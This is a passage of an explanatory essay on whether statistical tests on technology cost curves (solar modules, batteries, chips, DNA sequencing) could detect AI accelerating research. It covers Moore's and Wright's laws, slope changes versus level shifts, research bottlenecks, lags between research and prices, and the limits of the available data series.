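# Detecting an AI-driven acceleration in technology cost curves

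## Cost curves and what a change in their slope means

A cost curve tracks the cost of one unit of a technology's service, such as a watt of solar capacity or a sequenced human genome, over time. For many technologies, this cost has fallen by roughly the same percentage every year for decades. Researchers use this regularity mostly for forecasting, but it may also help show whether artificial intelligence is speeding up research and development. If it is, some of these costs should start falling faster, and a statistical test for a change in trend might detect this. Whether such a test could work depends first on what the regularity is and what would count as a departure from it.

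Solar modules are the standard example. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the price of a watt of photovoltaic capacity as about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. A chart of this roughly 2,330-fold fall is nearly useless on an ordinary axis. The drop from $1,910 to $955 takes up half the height of the chart, while the drop from $1.64 to $0.82, also a halving, is smaller than the thickness of the line. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal ratios, so every halving covers the same distance, and a cost that falls by the same percentage each year appears as a straight line.

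The formula for such a line is the general form of Moore's law:

p(t) = p(0)·exp(μt)

The generalized form of Moore's law is p(t) = p(0)e^(μt), where p(t) is the cost of a technology in year t, p(0) is its cost at the start, and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log p(t) = log p(0) + μt, a straight line with slope μ. The drift is negative when a technology is getting cheaper. A drift of -0.10 means that cost falls by 9.5% a year, which is close to 10%, but the difference is larger when costs fall faster. A drift of -0.50 means a fall of 39% a year. The law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years.

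Drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, varies widely between technologies. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated it for 51 products and technologies. It was -0.022 for primary aluminum, -0.121 for solar modules and -0.498 for transistors, so aluminum got about 2% cheaper each year, solar modules 11% and transistors 39%. Not everything gets cheaper. Farmer and Lafond note that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years without a trend, and that nuclear electricity has become more expensive. The technologies with steadily falling costs are a selected group, and even their costs fall unevenly. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which one unusual year permanently shifts the level of later costs.

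### Moore's law and Wright's law

There is an older rule, which the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of airplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. If x is cumulative production, then

p = B·x^(-w)

where B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(-w). Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives solar panels a learning rate of about 20% per doubling, an average over published estimates, during four decades in which the price went from $106 to $0.38 per watt. (The two end points by themselves imply nearer 24%, since cumulative capacity doubled almost 21 times.) Energy analysts still lean on the rule for projections. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of water electrolysis, warns that for young technologies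 the learning rate is either very uncertain or impossible to estimate from data.

The two laws suggest different reasons why things get cheaper. Under Moore's law, cost depends on the date, while under Wright's law it depends on how much the industry has made in total. Decades of data mostly don't settle which is right, and a small example from What's New Under the Sun's *How useful are learning curves, really?* shows why.

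Suppose that experience has no effect on cost whatsoever. Solar panels simply get 20% cheaper every two years, because of research done elsewhere. Suppose also that each 20% price cut doubles demand. The industry starts in 1976 with cumulative production of 0.4 megawatts, half of it from the latest two-year period. Setting the initial cost at 100 gives this history:

| Year | Cost | Cumulative production (MW) |
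|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 1978 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 1980 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 1982 | 51.2 | 3.2 |

Every doubling of cumulative production comes with a 20% fall in cost. An analyst who saw only the last two columns would report a perfect fit to Wright's law, with a learning rate of 20%, even though the example assumes that nobody learned anything from production. Lower prices caused the extra production.

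If cumulative production grows exponentially, x(t) = A·exp(gt), Wright's law gives a cost proportional to exp(-wgt), which is Moore's law with μ = -wg. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and real data fit it rather well. Lafond and colleagues estimated that cumulative production of solar modules grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year and that the exponent w was 0.380. These values predict a drift of -0.121 a year, which matches the drift measured from costs alone. The match is looser where production grew unevenly. For wind turbines, the predicted drift is -0.025 and the measured drift is -0.038.

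The best-known comparison of the two laws is in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013). They tested six formulas, including both laws, on yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, in series of 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later costs, and recording the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. One formula, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. For the other five, they had 37,745 forecast errors to compare.

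Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. At long horizons the difference was borderline statistically significant, but it was small: errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The two laws gave nearly the same forecasts for the reason Sahal had identified, which is that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. When Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different statistical model, Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it the actual future production figures, which a forecaster working in real time would have to guess.

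The choice of law hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters a good deal for detecting a change. Nagy and colleagues describe a case where the laws make different predictions. If the growth of solar production suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's. So a cost curve can bend downward because production is growing faster, even if research hasn't changed.

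Research appears in neither formula. On a strict reading of Moore's law, as Nagy and colleagues put it, progress depends on time and not on anything people control, including research. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) gives this reading some support, with evidence that long-run improvement rates do not depend on measures of effort such as the number of patents. But it also cites work in which research plays an important part that experience curves miss. If the strict reading were correct, faster research could never show up in a cost curve.

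But the line would also be straight if research mattered and had grown at a steady rate, as production did. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the AI research workforce and its computing power grew at a fairly fixed exponential rate before automation, which made up for ideas becoming harder to find and kept progress steady. On this view, μ has always included the speed of research, but nobody could see it there because that speed never changed abruptly. AI might cause such a change.

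### A faster fall and a one-off drop

Statisticians call a lasting change in the parameters of a series a structural break, and the date it happens a changepoint. Suppose a technology has been getting 10% cheaper each year. If the yearly fall becomes 20% and stays there, that is a slope change. If the cost instead drops by 30% at once and then resumes falling 10% a year, that is a level shift.

| Years after the break | Old trend, 10% a year | Slope change, 20% a year | Level shift, 30% at once, then 10% a year |
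|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $70 |
| 1 | $90 | $80 | $63 |
| 3 | $72.90 | $51.20 | $51.03 |
| 5 | $59.05 | $32.77 | $41.33 |
| 10 | $34.87 | $10.74 | $24.41 |

A year after the slope change, the product costs $80 instead of the $90 it would have cost on the old trend. A single good year could produce that 11% difference without any change in the trend. After ten years, the product costs less than a third of what it otherwise would have. On a logarithmic chart, the gap between the new line and the old one grows by the same amount each year. After the level shift, the new line runs parallel to the old one, and the product is 30% cheaper in every later year than it would have been.

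In year three, the two futures differ by only 17 cents, so someone who checked the price only then could tell that something had changed, but not which change it was. Before then, the level shift looks like the bigger event. The sequence of yearly changes distinguishes the two. Cost falls by 20% every year with the slope change, but by 37% in the first year and 10% in each later year with the level shift. An observer therefore needs several years of data from after the break, and an earlier warning partly assumes that the fall will continue.

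The distinction matters because AI could plausibly cause either a one-off drop in cost or a steeper decline. A single discovery made with AI's help, such as a better catalyst, would cut the cost once. A lasting rise in the pace of research would mean more such discoveries every year, and in yearly data a run of closely spaced drops is hard to distinguish from a steeper line. Both can also happen together, as the research group Epoch AI found in measures of AI capability, where the trend runs upward. In its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed an acceleration. The description that worked best across those three gave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

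Costs were breaking from their trends long before AI could have contributed. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in their data, but judged that they were not large or common enough to ruin forecasts. A break is therefore unusual enough to deserve an explanation, but is not enough on its own to show that AI caused it.

### What a warning would have to establish

A test for a slope change would be useful if it could warn that AI is speeding up research before other evidence makes this plain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of real-time indicators of rapid capability gains among the gaps in its field. Most of the proposed indicators rely on data from inside AI companies. That report suggests counting the experiments that AI agents run and measuring the share of code they write. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and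 colleagues (2026) worry that scores on capability tests may not reflect real automation, and propose tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. Outsiders can see these figures only if the companies release them, whereas the prices of technologies such as solar panels are public.

For AI research itself, some of the other evidence already exists. METR, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Prices would therefore change too late to give early warning that AI is speeding up AI research at that company. They could still reveal an acceleration in research on batteries or drugs, where nobody has made a comparable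 inspection.

A warning would need evidence that the trend changed, that research became faster, and that AI was the reason. A statistical test on a cost series can provide evidence only of the change in trend, though it is easy to assume that the other two follow.

A cost trend can change even when the pace of research does not. Solar costs had long been falling but rose for some years before 2013, which Nagy and colleagues attribute partly to more expensive materials. When such a price increase ends, costs fall unusually fast for a while, and a test that starts in the expensive years could wrongly register the recovery as an acceleration. The size of a change in slope also doesn't show how much research has sped up. Cotra estimates very roughly that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast to double the company's overall pace of progress, because their labor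 is only one of several inputs.

Research can also become more productive without AI being the cause. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview scored well above trend on a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The company interviewed the people involved and called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance" (quoted in the post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*). If that is right, the trend had changed and research had produced more than usual, but a test that counted the jump as a sign of AI speeding up research would have been wrong.

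Anthropic's safety policy separates some of these claims. As Cotra summarizes it, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. METR had to argue for the same two things, and the argument about causes was harder. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but only tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. The doubling was also uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed. METR reached these conclusions after 11 weeks with access to internal performance data, staffing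 figures and about 15 employees to interview. Somebody with only a price series would need other evidence that research had sped up at all, let alone that AI was the cause.

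## How AI in the laboratory would reach prices, and how soon

If an AI system started doing useful work in a battery laboratory tomorrow, battery prices would not change right away. The laboratory would first have to finish its projects sooner, or finish more of them. Some of those projects would then have to yield a better design, manufacturers would have to adopt it, and their costs would have to fall. Buyers would pay less only after that, and only if competition made sellers pass the saving on. Each step takes time, and some steps also reduce the effect on prices or spread it over many years.

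### From the research task to the price

In software the first link takes almost no time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop about automating AI research, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. One machine learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. The report also quotes Anthropic's claim that its security engineers now solve some problems three times as fast as when they had to read code for 10 to 15 minutes. Both examples concern single tasks that suit AI well, and the second comes from a company that sells the tool. The report also cites a study in which AI slowed some programmers down.

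AI companies have an advantage over laboratories in other fields because they know their own models' strengths and test them on their own kind of work. A model may need a lot of data from materials science or biology to be as useful there, and AI companies mostly lack that data. In that case, Toner and colleagues expect a lag between the automation of AI research and large effects on the outside world. The cost curves of batteries or drugs would start to show an effect only after that lag.

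In many fields, even the best experts can't complete a research project by reasoning alone. They run an experiment, look at the result and use it to design the next one. Simulations and robotic laboratories can shorten this loop, but it is unclear in how many fields they will work. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) contrasts software, where almost every stage is digital, with drug discovery and chips, which need physical processes that AI can't run inside a computer.

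Developing a cancer drug can take a lot of physical work. Jones (2025) describes the steps in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Researchers identify a mutation that causes cancer, work out the structure and function of the relevant protein, and look for a compound that disrupts the process with few side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, made one of these steps radically faster. In Jones's view, speeding up one step does not make drug design as a whole much faster.

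A software update can reach its users within days of the last test. A new generation of chips takes a few years to get from research to volume production, and a new drug commonly takes ten years or more to get from discovery to approval. These are order-of-magnitude figures for whole projects, not measurements of the delay between research and prices, which can be longer. A drug's price may not fall until most of a decade after approval, because patents usually keep cheaper copies off the market until 20 years after filing. Better drug research may not show up as lower prices at all, since much of what it produces is new drugs. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures the output of medical research by counting new drugs and falls in mortality from cancer and heart disease.

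Gradual adoption by manufacturers delays the signal and changes its shape. Suppose a new process cuts the cost of making a battery by 30%, and the industry converts a tenth of its capacity each year. Average cost then falls by an extra 3% of its starting level each year for ten years. During that decade, the single discovery looks like a slope change, though it would have been a level shift if every manufacturer had adopted it at once.

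Faster projects can make a technology cheaper without permanently steepening its cost curve. Suppose projects in a field last ten years and the same number start each year. If AI cuts the duration to seven years, results arrive three years early, but after the transition the field produces as many results per year as before. If costs were already falling 10% a year, a three-year lead makes the product 27% cheaper than it would have been, and costs then fall at the old rate again. For a lasting change in slope, the field has to complete more or better projects each year. Shorter projects can achieve this where each one has to wait for the results of the last, as with successive generations of a technology.

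### What extra research does to the slope

Suppose AI does raise the amount of effective research in a field. How the cost curve responds depends on whether ideas get harder to find. Economists describe this with an idea production function, which relates research effort to the rate of progress:

growth of A = α·S^λ·A^(-β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the watts of solar capacity that a dollar buys. S is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles what they find. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the technology advances. Bloom and colleagues set λ = 1. If cost is inversely proportional to A, the drift of the cost curve is the negative of A's growth rate.

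For growth to stay constant, research effort has to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. That happens when

growth of A = λ·(growth of S)/β

Chips fit this pattern. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling it takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, which is growth divided by research effort, fell by 6.8% a year. Dividing that decline by the 35% growth rate gives a β of about 0.2. For the whole US economy, they put β at 3.4. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity is down by a factor of 41. By their estimate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

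AI could raise S once, for example if every laboratory adopted the same tool and nothing improved after that, or it could make S grow faster year after year. The table compares an immediate doubling of research effort with a doubling of its growth rate, from 5% to 10% a year. In this example, the technology's cost has a drift of -0.10, research effort initially grows at 5% a year, and λ = 1, which makes β 0.5. The table leaves out all the delays between research and price.

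| Years after the change | Drift, effort doubled once | Cost as share of old trend | Drift, effort growing twice as fast | Cost as share of old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.200 | 100% | -0.100 | 100% |
| 5 | -0.164 | 67% | -0.124 | 94% |
| 10 | -0.144 | 51% | -0.146 | 79% |
| 20 | -0.123 | 38% | -0.176 | 42% |
| 40 | -0.107 | 29% | -0.196 | 7% |

After the one-off doubling, the drift jumps immediately to -0.20 and then gradually returns toward -0.10, because the extra researchers use up the easier ideas sooner and the remaining ones are harder to find. Cost ends up at a quarter of the level implied by its old trend, then falls at the old rate. In cost-curve terms, the doubling causes a slope change that fades over some decades and leaves a level shift.

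If research effort grows faster instead, the drift doesn't change at first, and after five years the product is only 6% cheaper than it would have been. But the drift keeps moving toward -0.20 and stays there for as long as research effort keeps up its new pace. A warning would most need to catch this case, but it has no sharp break for a test to find. After ten years the two cases have almost the same drift, so the slope at that point wouldn't be enough to tell whether the acceleration was fading or still building.

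The size of the eventual gain depends heavily on β. With λ = 1, doubling research effort once eventually multiplies A by 2^(1/β). That is a factor of 32 at the β for chips, 1.23 at the β for the US economy, and 1.17 for corn yields, using the lower of two estimates of β, 4.5. In all three cases, the growth rate initially doubles. The change would be easier to see in chips, because doubling a growth rate of 35% is a far larger change than doubling one of 1.5%.

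### What the remaining tasks allow

The table assumed that AI could double research effort. Whether it can depends on the work that AI doesn't speed up. If a share s of a project's time goes to tasks that AI makes k times as fast, and the tasks have to follow one another, the whole project becomes

1/((1 - s) + s/k)

times as fast. As k grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 - s). Computer scientists know the rule as Amdahl's law. Imagine a ten-year drug project with three years of analysis and design and seven years of laboratory work and trials. An AI system that did the first part instantly would make the project at most 10/7, or about 1.4, times as fast. If AI did that part only ten times as fast, the gain would be 1.37. Nearly all of the possible benefit comes from fairly ordinary speedups, and a superhuman AI system that still had to wait for the trials would add very little.

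Benjamin Jones builds a fuller model on the same idea. It treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, with a fixed budget to spread across them. How much AI can do depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and a parameter θ for the strength of bottlenecks. At θ = 1, overall output is the ordinary average of the outputs of all the tasks, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. At θ = -1, it is the harmonic average, in which the weakest tasks count most. Ahmadpoor and Jones had earlier studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and estimated θ at about -1 for the median field.

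The other number the model needs is the share of research spending that goes to things other than labor. US and OECD figures put this at about one third. With θ = -1, Jones calculates how much faster progress would initially become, for a given budget, in several extreme cases:

| Change in AI or other machines | Initial rate of progress, as a multiple of the old rate |
|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at half of today's non-labor tasks | 1.44 |
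| Infinitely productive at all of today's non-labor tasks | 2.25 |
| As productive as today's machines, but doing every research task | 2.25 |
| Infinitely productive, and takes over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely productive, and takes over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

The third row also assumes that machines perform half of all tasks at the start. The last two rows assume that all machines, including telescopes and centrifuges, become infinitely productive, so their values are upper limits even within the model.

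If a third of the work takes no time at all, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1/(1 - 1/3), or 1.5. Jones's formula gives the square of that, 2.25, because it also counts the money saved. Tasks that used to absorb a third of the budget now cost nothing, so the laboratory can spend half as much again on the tasks that remain. The saved time multiplies progress by 1.5, and the saved money multiplies it by 1.5 again. This works only where extra spending speeds up the work. A laboratory can hire more chemists, but it can't get a trial's five-year results in two years by spending more. For fields that depend on such trials, the lower figure from Amdahl's law is the safer guide.

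In the model, acceleration depends much more on how many research tasks AI takes over than on how well it does them. For a tenfold acceleration at θ = -1, AI would have to take over about half of today's human research tasks, however good it was at them. If it took over 80%, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough. Jones supports the case for strong bottlenecks with an example from his own field, economics. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not sped up by anything like that ratio.

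Jones's multiples refer to the initial rate of progress. How much of the gain lasts depends on whether ideas get harder to find, as in the idea production function. He expects the later effect to be smaller than the initial one for steadily improving technologies such as chips.

Applying the two lower multiples to drifts that Lafond and colleagues estimated gives an idea of the size of the signal:

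| Technology | Yearly fall in cost now | If progress is 1.44 times as fast | If progress is 2.25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminum | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 16% | 24% |
| Transistors | 39% | 51% | 67% |

These figures are probably too high, because they are calculated as if research caused the entire fall in cost. If half of the fall came from research and the rest from larger factories and cheaper materials, multiplying the research contribution by 1.44 would multiply the drift by 1.22, and solar modules would get about 14% cheaper a year instead of 11%. The calculation also assumes that the whole effect arrives at once, whereas the chain of delays would phase it in. The cost of aluminum would most likely fall by about an extra percentage point a year, or less.

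Jones points out that bottlenecks limit productivity across the economy at two levels, first among the tasks within each research field and again when the fields combine into overall productivity, where the slowest fields count most. Only the first kind affects the cost curve of a single technology, such as solar modules, so an acceleration could be plain in a few cost curves while economic growth barely changed.

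### Feedback between fields

So far the equation has taken research effort as given, but better technology can add to that effort, as when better chips make AI research more productive. In a simple one-field version, S rises in proportion to A^f, where f is the strength of the feedback. With λ = 1, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(f - β). If f is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than the feedback raises research effort, and growth slows. If f is larger than β, growth speeds up with each advance.

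*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out such a condition for a network of research sectors. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one sector help research in others, and in the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. One simple simulation follows trends in AI progress and assumes that software research is fully automated, along with just 5% of research in other sectors. Within six years, growth in the model reaches a singularity, meaning that it becomes infinite.

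In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) expects a longer wait, because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test or which matrix to invert, and growth can't take off until AI has removed the vast majority of such weak links. The disagreement is partly about timing. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist but find that they don't overturn the result if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. How fast it will spread is an empirical question that can't be answered by simulation.

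A drug that entered research at the start of the six-year simulation would probably not have reached the market by the end, and new chip factories would have had time for perhaps two generations of products. Cost curves in the slow fields would therefore still look normal when the acceleration in software was nearly over. Prices work best as a warning in the slower scenarios, where feedback is weak or the bottlenecks hold, because progress then speeds up gradually over decades and prices have time to reflect it.

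### Measures closer to the laboratory

Detecting an acceleration sooner requires looking at earlier stages of the path from research to prices. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, four of which are directly relevant to whether AI is changing how research is done.

The simplest measure is the capital share of research spending, which is the cost of computing for research and development divided by all research and development spending. If AI takes over work that people used to do, money should move from salaries to computing. Companies already keep the accounts, so the share is easy to calculate. But a rise is ambiguous, because the share also goes up when a company trains bigger models or pays more for chips, whether or not AI does any research.

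A further problem is that, in Benjamin Jones's model, the share of the laboratory's budget that goes to machines (the capital share) can fall even as AI speeds up research. Automating more tasks raises the share, but better machines lower it, because the laboratory needs to spend less on the tasks they do. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and take a third of the budget, with θ = -1. If they become four times as productive at those tasks, their share of the budget falls from 33% to 20%, while research speeds up by 44%. An observer who expected an acceleration to raise the capital share would wrongly conclude that there hadn't been one. In practice AI would probably spread to more tasks as it improved, and the two effects could cancel, leaving the capital share flat while research accelerated.

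Measuring how researchers spend their time avoids that difficulty. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing the output of AI systems. A large shift from doing the work to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. But the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff may not want it on their computers. Time use can also change when a company changes its priorities.

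A third metric is how a company divides its computing power. If the share running AI systems for internal use grows relative to the share serving customers, the company is probably relying on AI for its own research. But this is among the figures companies guard most closely, and in 2024 many stopped disclosing even how much computing power they used for training.

The fourth measure, the yearly percentage fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on some test, comes closest to a cost curve. Like a price, it measures results rather than inputs, and it can change without anyone first building a factory. But it also can't identify the cause of a change any better than a price can. A faster fall could come from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs, and AI may not have helped produce even the better algorithms.

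Most of these metrics are early only relative to prices. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many are lagging indicators, which record automation after it has happened. They also warn that progress may be far from proportional to automation. If AI took over almost every task but one human activity, such as choosing the research direction, still held back progress, the metrics would show heavy automation without any acceleration. When AI finally took over that last activity, progress could jump while the metrics hardly moved. In Jones's formula, for example, raising the automated share of human tasks from 90% to 95% raises his upper limit from 225 times to 900 times.

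According to Toner and colleagues, benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, can be leading indicators, because a system has to be able to do a task before anyone relies on it for that task. The researchers found several benchmarks for software engineering and a few for running experiments, but none for coming up with research ideas or setting a research strategy, which are the tasks most likely to remain bottlenecks. Signs from inside companies, such as the size of the tasks that staff hand over to AI, reflect real work but are lagging indicators.

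More data of this kind would help show how far automation has gone, but Toner and colleagues doubt that it would settle where automation leads. Most participants in their workshop expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or a plateau, and each camp could explain away evidence for the other's view. If AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting rapid progress could blame poor software tools that would soon be fixed. If AI took over more and more research tasks, those expecting a plateau could reply that these were the tasks that are easy to specify and check, and that the hard ones were still to come. Toner and colleagues conclude that an explosive acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

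| Measure | When it would move | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of research tasks | Before laboratories rely on AI for the task | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Researchers' use of time | As staff hand work to AI | Changes for other reasons, and raises privacy concerns |
| Capital share of research spending | As budgets shift | Rises with larger training runs, and can fall as AI improves |
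| Computing power needed for a fixed score | When better models appear | Does not separate AI's help from other causes |
| Price of the finished product | After research, adoption and competition | Late, and open to many influences besides research |

Prices are the last indicator to change, with a lag that ranges from months in software to a decade or more in drugs, and a statistical test needs further time to detect the change. But a lasting extra fall in the cost of a battery shows that the technology has become cheaper, and most of the earlier indicators are weaker evidence of this. Heavy use of AI in a laboratory, for example, doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. Prices are also public, unlike most figures from inside companies.

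The two kinds of evidence would be more useful together. If time records and budgets showed that battery laboratories handed much of their work to AI in 2027, and battery designs usually took about four years to reach the market, battery costs should start falling faster around 2031. A faster fall in 2028 would be too early and point to some other cause.

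## Which cost series exist and what they measure

A prediction that battery costs will fall faster from about 2031 can be checked only if someone is still recording those costs in the 2030s in the same way as today. The largest collections of cost data stop before modern AI. The series that are still updated cover only a handful of technologies, and some have data that is years out of date.

### The historical collections

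Béla Nagy and his collaborators built the best-known collection of cost series, the Performance Curve Database, at the Santa Fe Institute. They gathered figures from research articles, government reports, market research and other publications. Their comparison of forecasting formulas covers 62 technologies. They included whatever they could find, as long as the product kept the same basic function throughout and the series had at least ten years of production figures and of costs or prices, without gaps. They warn that the data almost certainly contain significant errors of unknown size, and they rely on the number of independent series to keep those errors random overall. Relying on many series is reasonable when comparing formulas across 62 technologies, but it isn't possible when testing a single technology.

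Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from this database, added a few series from elsewhere and removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies. They then kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant decline at the 10% level. This sample is lopsided, since 39 of the 53 series are for chemicals and metals. The other 14 cover four energy technologies, four kinds of electronic hardware, three consumer goods, two foods and DNA sequencing.

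Half of the 53 series have 15 yearly points or fewer, and only six have more than 30. The longest, for American milk, has 79. Many of the chemical series stop around 1972 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year. No series goes beyond 2013, and Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), which republishes the collection, lists no date for a next update. The collection can't show whether anything has changed since 2013, but it is still useful for finding out how often trends changed before AI could have been the cause, and therefore how often a test would raise a false alarm.

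### Series that are still running

Leaving aside the prices of AI models themselves, an observer in late 2026 has about five places to look.

Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) takes its recent figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The chart's August 2025 update added the average price for 2024. A price change in January 2024 would therefore have reached the chart 19 months later, and only as part of the annual average. For batteries, the usual source is a yearly survey by the research company BloombergNEF, which normally comes out near the end of the year it covers.

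Chip prices come out much faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics includes chips in its producer price index (PPI), a monthly measure of the prices that American producers receive. For example, it released the January 2018 figures on February 15, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018).

The best long series on the cost of computing itself comes from academic work that nobody updates on a schedule. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends a price series to 2022 that the economist William Nordhaus had built from the performance of successive machines. DNA sequencing has a similar problem. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks costs at the centers it funds, but the figures in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) end in 2022. In November 2026,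 the page still listed its next update for December.

| Series | Publisher | How often | How current in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | Our World in Data, from IRENA | Yearly | About eight months after the end of each year |
| Lithium-ion batteries | BloombergNEF | Yearly | Near the end of the year covered |
| Chips, US producer prices | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Monthly | About two weeks after the end of each month |
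| Cost of computing | Coyle and Hampton | Once | Ends in 2022 |
| DNA sequencing | Our World in Data, from the genome institute | Irregularly | Ends in 2022 |
| 66 technologies | Our World in Data, from Farmer and Lafond | No longer | Ends in 2013 |

If AI had begun to speed up sequencing research in 2023, this cost series would not yet cover any year in which the effect could appear.

### What can go wrong with the numbers

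A cost curve makes sense only if its unit stays the same. Farmer and Lafond consider electricity a favorable case because a kilowatt-hour today does the same work as one in 1950. Even so, part of the historical rise in the cost of coal and nuclear power came from making power stations cleaner and safer. Television sets are a much worse case because their quality has improved enormously, and a price per set doesn't measure that. Farmer and Lafond wanted to correct for such changes but found the work prohibitive, and dropping every doubtful series would have left them with little data. This matters for detecting AI's influence because faster research may produce better products instead of cheaper ones, and a series without a quality correction would then show no change.

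Many series also record prices, although the quantity of interest is production cost, and the two can diverge for years. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* describes recent undercutting among major Chinese solar manufacturers. Module prices dropped sharply before stabilizing. Suppose a module costs 80 cents to make and sells for a dollar. A price war that eliminates the profit cuts the price by 20% without any technical progress. If manufacturers then restore their margins while production gets cheaper, the price can stay flat despite the progress.

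Long series usually join several sources, and the joins can look like breaks in the cost curve. The solar series uses one academic compilation for 1975–2003, Farmer and Lafond's figures for 2004–2009, and IRENA's index, which tracks modules sold in Europe, from 2010. If two sources report different price levels for the same year, joining them produces a false level shift. Analysts can remove the shift by rescaling one source to match the other in a year they share, but a false slope change remains if the sources cover products that get cheaper at different rates. Coyle and Hampton had a similar problem with computer performance because the standard test software changed twice during the period they studied. They linked its three versions through machines that had run more than one.

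Published figures can also change. In its November 2024 version, Our World in Data described its IRENA figures as prices of thin-film modules until late 2013 and as a global index after that. The August 2025 description mentions only the global index, for all years since 2010. Some revisions don't affect the slope. For example, the 2026 version states prices in 2025 dollars instead of 2024 dollars, which multiplies every figure by the same factor. But a change in what a series covers can alter the slope, so a fair trial of an early-warning test has to use the figures that were available at the time.

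The collections favor technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required ten years of data, which excludes a product that failed after five. Farmer and Lafond's test for improvement removed another 13 technologies, including crude oil, gas-fired power and nuclear electricity. That made sense for studying technologies that improve, but it is a drawback for detecting AI's influence. A technology whose cost suddenly began to fall after decades of being flat would be an especially striking case, and the collections would leave it out.

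### How microprocessor prices seemed to stop falling

The US producer price index for microprocessors, the main processing chips in computers, shows how badly a series can go wrong even when a capable agency produces it every month. According to the index, microprocessor prices fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 26% a year from 2004 to 2009, and only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. This appeared to be a dramatic slowdown in one of the fastest-improving technologies in history.

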